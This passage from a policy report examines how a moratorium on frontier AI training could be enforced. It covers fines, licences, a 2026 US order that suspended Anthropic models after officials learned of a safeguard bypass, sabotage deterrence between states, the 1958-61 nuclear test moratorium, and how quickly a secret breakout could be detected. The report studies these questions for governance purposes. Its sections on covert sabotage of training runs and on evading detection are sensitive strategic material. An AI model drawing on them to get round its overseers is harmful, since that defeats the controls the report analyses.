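Most small, specialised models would be unaffected by a frontier moratorium, but a strict one would affect some public projects. Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium that trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and published everything, including the data. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is six times the draft treaty's limit, though the model is nowhere near the frontier. The treaty's exemption for safe work could perhaps cover such a project, but whoever granted exemptions would gain a lot of power over which countries could build their own models.

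The strongest argument for openness is that it guards against concentrated power. During a moratorium, the companies with the best closed models could keep selling them while the agreement prevented anyone from building better ones. This would fit David Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants to suppress cheaper open-source rivals. Those rivals are a commercial threat. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model came within three points of the closed leader at 60% of the price.

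Whether a moratorium would protect closed companies from competition depends on what open developers may do while it lasts. If they could train and publish models up to the level at which the leaders had stopped, they would close most of the gap within a year, and customers could get similar models elsewhere for less. This would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than the moratorium protected them. But it would also make the capabilities of their last models permanently available to anyone, without safeguards. Banning such releases would avoid this danger but protect the closed companies' business, so the parties would need another check on those companies, such as price controls or a duty to give researchers and poorer countries access.

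## What could be done if a party broke the agreement?

A country's police and courts can act against a company that trains a banned model. No court can compel the United States or China, so if a government breaks the agreement, the others must either penalize it or accept the breach. A company's secret training run also becomes its government's breach if the government knows about it and does nothing. Scher and colleagues would hold each government responsible for banned research within its borders, even when a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

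### A company that defies its own government

The simplest legal tool is a licence. If anyone starting a training run above the compute threshold must have one, prosecutors have to prove only that an unlicensed run took place, not that the model was dangerous.

Fines work only if they are very large. Suppose a company expects a banned model to earn it $20 billion and thinks regulators have a 50% chance of noticing. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed $40 billion if it keeps the model after being caught, or $20 billion if it loses the model. The European Union's AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the cap is $1.5 billion, a third of the cost of a site with 100,000 H100s.

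Prison deters executives more than fines, which they can pass on to shareholders. Scher and colleagues want every country to penalise individual researchers as well as organisations. For the most serious cases, their model is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for disclosing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. Much milder penalties would probably deter most engineers, who want a legal job and a salary. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

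None of these penalties stops a training run already under way, but cutting off the developer's access to chips does. Anthropic has trained its models largely in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, so a government could halt much of its training by giving orders to those two suppliers. Google owns its data centres, so to halt its training officials would have to go to the sites or to the electricity company.

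### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States has shown how quickly it can stop a release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, a government letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around the models' safeguards.

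Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but had never sent one this broad. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review. The department had therefore acted alone to withdraw a product worldwide in one evening, without a hearing or a judge's involvement.

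The department reversed the export controls almost as fast as it had imposed them. It first let selected partners use the models, then withdrew the controls after reassessing the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that access began to return on 1 July.

The order did not forbid training, so Anthropic could have started training its next model that night with American staff. Its legal basis was doubtful even for restricting a model's release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States apply when someone "releases" the technology, but a customer who types a question never sees the weights or the code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Export law would be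 an even weaker basis for a training ban, because a training run by American staff in an American data centre exports nothing. The US government would probably need a new statute to stop such a run.

Anthropic obeyed at once, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen with a company determined to resist. The same order could not have worked on an open-weight model.

European officials have similar powers and limits. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine their developers. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which gives officials early notice of some training runs. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far that exemption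 reaches. The Commission could bar a company from the European market over a model it trained in Texas, but could not shut down the chips used to train it.

### A state that breaks out or never joins

Against a state, the other parties can choose from measures of increasing severity. The quickest ones are not always the mildest.

| Response | Time to take effect | Cost to those who use it | Main weakness |
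|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and extra inspections | Days | Very little | Needs the accused state's cooperation |
| Resumption by the others | Days to weeks | They lose the pause | Restarts the race |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Lost trade | A determined government may endure them |
| Chip denial | Months to years | Lost sales | Leaves installed chips running |
| Sabotage | Hours, after long preparation | Retaliation | May only delay the project |
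| Military force | Hours to days | Possibly war | Reaches only known sites |

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes all of these responses except resuming development. After finding a violation, its Executive Council could demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft also allows stronger measures, which it calls Protective Actions, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any member could take them on credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, even a non-signatory. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

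The draft sets limits on such attacks. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear-armed member might break that promise, and a state that never signed has not made it. The council would review each attack afterwards, subject to the same American and Chinese vetoes as its other decisions. The legal argument is also strained, because it relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

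The precedents for sanctions, sabotage and military strikes mostly involve nuclear weapons, with mixed results. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran accepted limits in 2015. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but both countries still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept building more under sanctions.

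Slow measures would work better against most holdouts than against a superpower. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without restraining anyone else, the next country would probably need a couple of years to reach today's frontier. That leaves time for sanctions, and denying chips should work well against a country with no advanced chip factories. The members could also offer a holdout security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses. But China has a large stock of chips and makes its own, so cutting off new supplies would do little to stop a training run that it could begin the same week.

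### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that militaries want the capabilities it would ban, and that each side would keep working for fear that the other was doing so in secret. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threat instead. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and knowing this would deter states from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

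The attacks would start with covert interference, such as corrupting a training run, and escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities. To reduce the danger, the governments would explain in advance what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacked a site that was only serving customers. The clearest provocation would be the start of recursive self-improvement.

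Critics doubt that a country could tell from abroad when a rival's AI progress justified a strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service while Washington concludes that it is racing ahead. The opposite mistake could be just as serious, since a country that counts chips could overlook a rival's better algorithm. If each side fears that the other will strike on weak evidence, each has a reason to strike first.

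Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that threats can work without a precise trigger. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and that nobody has taken down the US power grid. They also cite projections that automated research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

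The gradual arrival of automated research is harder to respond to. Agents already do part of OpenAI's research, and there may be no clear point at which their share becomes alarming. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, and that waiting until the last step to attack would leave almost no margin for error. It proposes drawing the line instead at making advanced chips or gathering them into large clusters, which outsiders can see sooner. A moratorium's compute threshold would be a similar line.

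MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. A developer whose training run is corrupted can resume from its last saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but didn't halt any. A few games are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Stuxnet's limited effect in Iran.

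Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state, because giving up a project would leave it about as badly off as having a rival wreck it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending against sabotage takes money and time, and that a state that continued anyway would reveal its intentions. The RAND objection is weaker under a moratorium, because a party that complied would keep its data centres and the income from its existing models, while a party that provoked an attack could lose both.

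The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security could make covert sabotage impossible and leave missiles as the only threat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a government that feared for its country's survival might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from racing to build superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They may be right, but bombing a nuclear power's data centre would still be just as dangerous.

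A site has to be found before anyone can sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily. Their argument is convincing for a site with 100,000 chips, but one with 10,000 would be easier to hide. The threat of attack would give governments another reason to hide their projects.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose reducing the fear of losing the race by making the United States resilient enough that a rival's breakthrough would not be decisive. The US government has not settled on any of these approaches. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national deterrence strategy to fill a "significant gap", with a detailed classified plan and a short public statement of how the country would respond to attacks on its AI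 industry. A moratorium would need the same two documents for breaches of its terms.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers once tried something very close to a conditional moratorium. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, said it would stop testing but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain did not stop too. Those two countries went ahead with tests they had already planned, and the Soviets resumed in September. By then President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva, provided the Soviets also refrained. Britain had made the same offer.

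The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to finish their nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium began. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in seven weeks. The Soviet Union tested after the deadline, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its pledge, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. The Soviets then stopped too, and none of the three tested again for almost three years.

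The nuclear testing moratorium rested only on public statements, with no treaty or inspectors, and those statements grew weaker. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did.

France, which had not joined the moratorium on nuclear testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960 and had tested three more by the end of April 1961. The Soviet Union complained that a member of NATO was testing while its allies claimed to have stopped. The moratorium still lasted a year and a half after the first French test, mainly because France was so far behind that its bombs did not threaten either superpower's position.

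On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume in the autumn, while his diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August, blaming tension over Berlin and the French tests, and exploded the first bomb two days later. More than fifty tests followed in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made.

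The United States was not ready to resume atmospheric testing when the Soviet Union did. President Kennedy ordered underground tests, and the first took place on 15 September 1961, but a full atmospheric series did not begin until the following April, nearly eight months after the Soviet one. In March 1962 Kennedy said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb the next year. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on these conditions: vigorous underground testing, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better detection of other countries' tests. Most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground after 1963. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but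 weapons development continued.

An AI moratorium could probably survive a holdout as far behind as France was, though any party that wanted to leave could use the holdout as an excuse. A holdout four months from the frontier would be much more dangerous. The Soviet resumption suggests that inspectors should look for preparations as well as banned runs, which might include assembling training data, moving engineers back onto a dormant project, or reserving a large block of chips. The partial treaty of 1963 is less encouraging for people who want to stop AI development altogether, because a ban on large training runs alone could lead developers to pursue the same goals through algorithm research and automated laboratories.

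### The penalty that ends the agreement

Resuming development is the most credible threat because the injured party would want to do it anyway. Sanctions also hurt the economy of the country that imposes them, and bombing a data centre could start a war, so a party that broke the agreement may doubt that its rivals would do either.

But resuming development punishes a violator only if it valued the pause. It does not punish a government that wanted a race and was looking for a head start, and it ends the pause for every party that complied. In September 1961, resumption left the United States free to test nuclear weapons again but did not slow the Soviet test series.

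An automatic rule is also dangerous when evidence is poor. If each of nine developers had a 2% chance per year of facing a convincing but false accusation, the moratorium would have a 17% chance of ending by mistake in its first year and a 60% chance within five. Two Soviet tests would have ended the 1958 moratorium within days if Eisenhower had been bound to respond in kind. His restraint allowed nearly three years without tests, though it may also have taught Moscow that small violations would go unpunished.

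An automatic right to resume training after a breach would do less damage if it let the other parties train only up to the violator's level before everyone stopped again. This would work only if inspectors could confirm that the violator had stopped, and it would still leave the world with several models more dangerous than any that existed before the breach.

### How much warning would the others need?

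A government that breaks the agreement openly gives the others the most warning. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take it about a month. The other parties could resume training well before then, since OpenAI reassigned most of its Astra chips within a week in August. The government would therefore gain a few weeks at most, as long as the others had kept their teams and chips ready. So the agreement should treat the expulsion of inspectors as a breach within days, without waiting for proof of a banned run.

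Secret breakouts are much harder to answer in time, because the other parties must discover the project early enough to restart before it overtakes them. In Gan's model of two countries, a follower that cheats at the start of a pause needs twelve months to overtake the halted leader. If the leader takes one month to restart, it has eleven months to notice. With the two-thirds yearly chance of discovery used earlier in this report, the leader has about a 62% chance of noticing in time. After two years of accumulating chips, the follower needs only 5.7 months, and the leader's chance falls to 34%. If AI had also made the follower's research three times as fast, the leader's chance would be 8%.

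These figures come from a simple model, but they show why early warning matters more than the response once AI can do most of the research. By then sanctions would be far too slow, and even resuming development immediately might be too late. Better detection would help, as would anything that makes a breakout take longer. Scher and colleagues think that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen a breakout to a decade or more, but they decided against this because people would lose access to existing models. Unplugging the fast cables between racks would add much less time, but it would also be a far smaller sacrifice.

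Staying ready to restart has a drawback, because a party that can restart within a week can also break out within a week. The military chiefs' conditions of 1963 implied the same about nuclear tests. Scher and colleagues mention a way to respond faster without keeping everyone ready to race: the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Another option is to place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. Either measure would make a breakout from declared sites nearly pointless. But a switch that works in seconds could also destroy hospitals' and businesses' computing over a false alarm, and a hacker who gained control of it could trigger it even if no one had broken the agreement.
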